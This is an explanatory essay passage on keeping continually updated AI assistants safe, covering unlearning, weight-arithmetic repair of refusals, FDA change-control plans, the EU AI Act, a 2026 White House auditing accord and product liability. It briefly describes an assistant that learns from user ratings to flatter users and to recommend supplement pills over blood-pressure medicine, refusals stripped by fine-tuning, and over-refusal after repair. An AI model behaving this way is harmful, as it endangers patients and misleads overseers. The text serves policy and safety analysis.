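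A product that keeps learning may also relearn behavior it was trained to forget. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) used unlearning to make language models forget a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. An assistant that has unlearned the pills could recover the habit from a few new ratings. These experiments are two years old and used models much weaker than today's, so better methods may exist. Even so, a developer should test a repaired model again after its next ordinary update.

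### Adding and subtracting weight changes

If an update has weakened refusals, the developer can try to add them back by arithmetic. As in SafeLoRA, v is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of a version without that training. The repaired weights are

θ(repaired) = θ(damaged) + γ v

where γ sets the size of the correction. Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024). It reduced harmful answers from 18.6 to 5.1 percent in models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent in models with all their weights fine-tuned, while preserving most of their performance on the new task. Merging with a safety-trained adapter gave Djuhera and colleagues a similar improvement.

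These repairs need little or no training, but a large correction may cause over-refusal. Damage from longer training is also harder to reverse, as Lee and colleagues found when they removed the largest parts of a harmful update.

Adding refusals wouldn't stop the assistant from recommending the pills, so the developer might instead subtract the weight change from the one bad update and keep the other 47. This assumes that the later updates would have been the same without the bad one. Suppose the bad update raised a weight by 0.8, and honest ratings then removed a tenth of the remaining excess in each of the next ten updates. The excess would now be only 0.28, so subtracting 0.8 would leave the weight 0.52 too low. The assistant might then avoid recommending any treatment for high blood pressure, including the right ones.

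For a serious fault, retraining from a good checkpoint is safer than weight arithmetic if the developer can find most of the bad data. Weight arithmetic is more useful for restoring refusals quickly, provided the developer tests the model for over-refusal before releasing it.

### Medical software and changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical software have already had to decide how much a product may change before they review it again. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law created an exception for manufacturers that submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

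FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, assess their effects, and explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.

If the health assistant were a medical device, its plan might cover monthly retraining on questions about drug interactions. The developer could commit to releasing a new version only if it answers at least 95 percent of an independent test set correctly and complies with no more than 3 percent of 2,000 harmful requests. Releasing a version that missed either limit would violate the plan, and teaching the assistant to recommend doses for children would fall outside it, so the developer would probably need a new authorization to do either.

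Under the December 2024 text of its guidance, the FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and it suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates can alter. A plan should state how often the software will update, and whether every copy will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. Changes should be specific and testable. Developers would find this hard to achieve with an assistant that learns whatever its users reward, because they can't list in advance what it will learn.

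Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the law requires them to compare the new one with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes. This prevents a series of small declines from becoming the standard for the next product. Once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission, that version can serve as the comparison.

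Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4 percent) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The public documents for 72 percent of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

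The plans are also largely untested on systems that keep learning. An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI, the kind behind chat assistants.

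The FDA is still working out how to regulate those. It published a discussion paper on August 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm Katten notes that the paper raises continuous learning in deployed devices and the need to monitor the underlying foundation model. Monitoring matters because a medical company may build its product on another company's model, and an update to that model can change the product even if the manufacturer has done nothing.

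### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also allows for planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or prices health insurance, the provider must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

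Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. For example, a recruitment system that rejects most applicants from one university might collect little evidence about how well those applicants perform, and later training could reinforce the mistake. It is less clear whether the article covers an assistant that learns to flatter users from their ratings, since that bias starts with the users.

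These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and insurance, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices.

Separate obligations for general-purpose models, which most chat assistants run on, have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The amount of computing is a poor guide to an update's safety, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten examples.

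### Auditors under the White House accord

The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose assistants. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that creates no legal requirements. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

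The auditor is to assess whether each company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the accord as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The controls are meant to track models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

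Updates to deployed models seem to fall within this scope because they involve training. But the four commitments don't mention flattery, poisoned ratings, rollback or new tests after each update. If a company's controls are designed only to detect dangerous knowledge, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls work while the assistant tells patients to replace their medicine with pills.

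The companies have promised to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm audits a company's controls after helping design them. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

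She also welcomes a new certification scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. A model that gets a new checkpoint every five hours could go through about 430 releases between tests. A quarterly auditor would learn more by examining how the developer tests and approves each update than by testing whichever version is running that day.

### Who is responsible for a changed model

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continual learning would unsettle much of this regulation. Some laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models need stricter rules. If a model gained new abilities from its users, both that figure and an audit before release would be less reliable guides to what it can do. Some scholars want to regulate companies' practices instead of individual models, but Wilf-Townsend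 expects this to be difficult too, because important changes could happen after the developer has finished its part.

His main example concerns liability. A developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent who uses the product for some time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but may have had no way of understanding it, while the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. Today AI companies usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them an obvious target for regulation.

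Wilf-Townsend presents this as a possible future, and it applies best to models that learn separately for each user. When users share a model, as they do with the health assistant, the developer still chooses which of their ratings to train on, what to reward and when to release a new version. Rules can also govern how developers allow their models to change, as the FDA's plans do and as Wilf-Townsend himself suggests. The hardest case is a private copy that learns on a user's own computer, because neither the developer nor a regulator may be able to see how it has changed.

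One reason to place more responsibility on the two companies than on the agent is that they are better able to detect the problem. Suppose the product approves 80 percent of applicants from one group and 70 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. An agent with 50 applicants from each group couldn't reliably distinguish this gap from chance. A software company with 5,000 from each easily could, if its customers' copies had changed in similar ways. It could also submit identical applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. The original developer is better placed to warn customers that further training can weaken safeguards, and it would struggle to claim that this effect was unforeseeable after the experiments of the past few years.

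The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

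Under these rules, a patient who replaced blood pressure medicine with the supplement company's pills and then had a stroke might have a claim against the assistant's developer, which chose to train on the ratings. The directive wouldn't resolve Wilf-Townsend's insurance case, because it covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not discrimination by itself.

The patient would still have to show what the assistant recommended and why. If a court orders a developer to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, the court can presume the product was defective. A developer that rolls back a harmful update therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep the faulty checkpoint and its training record.
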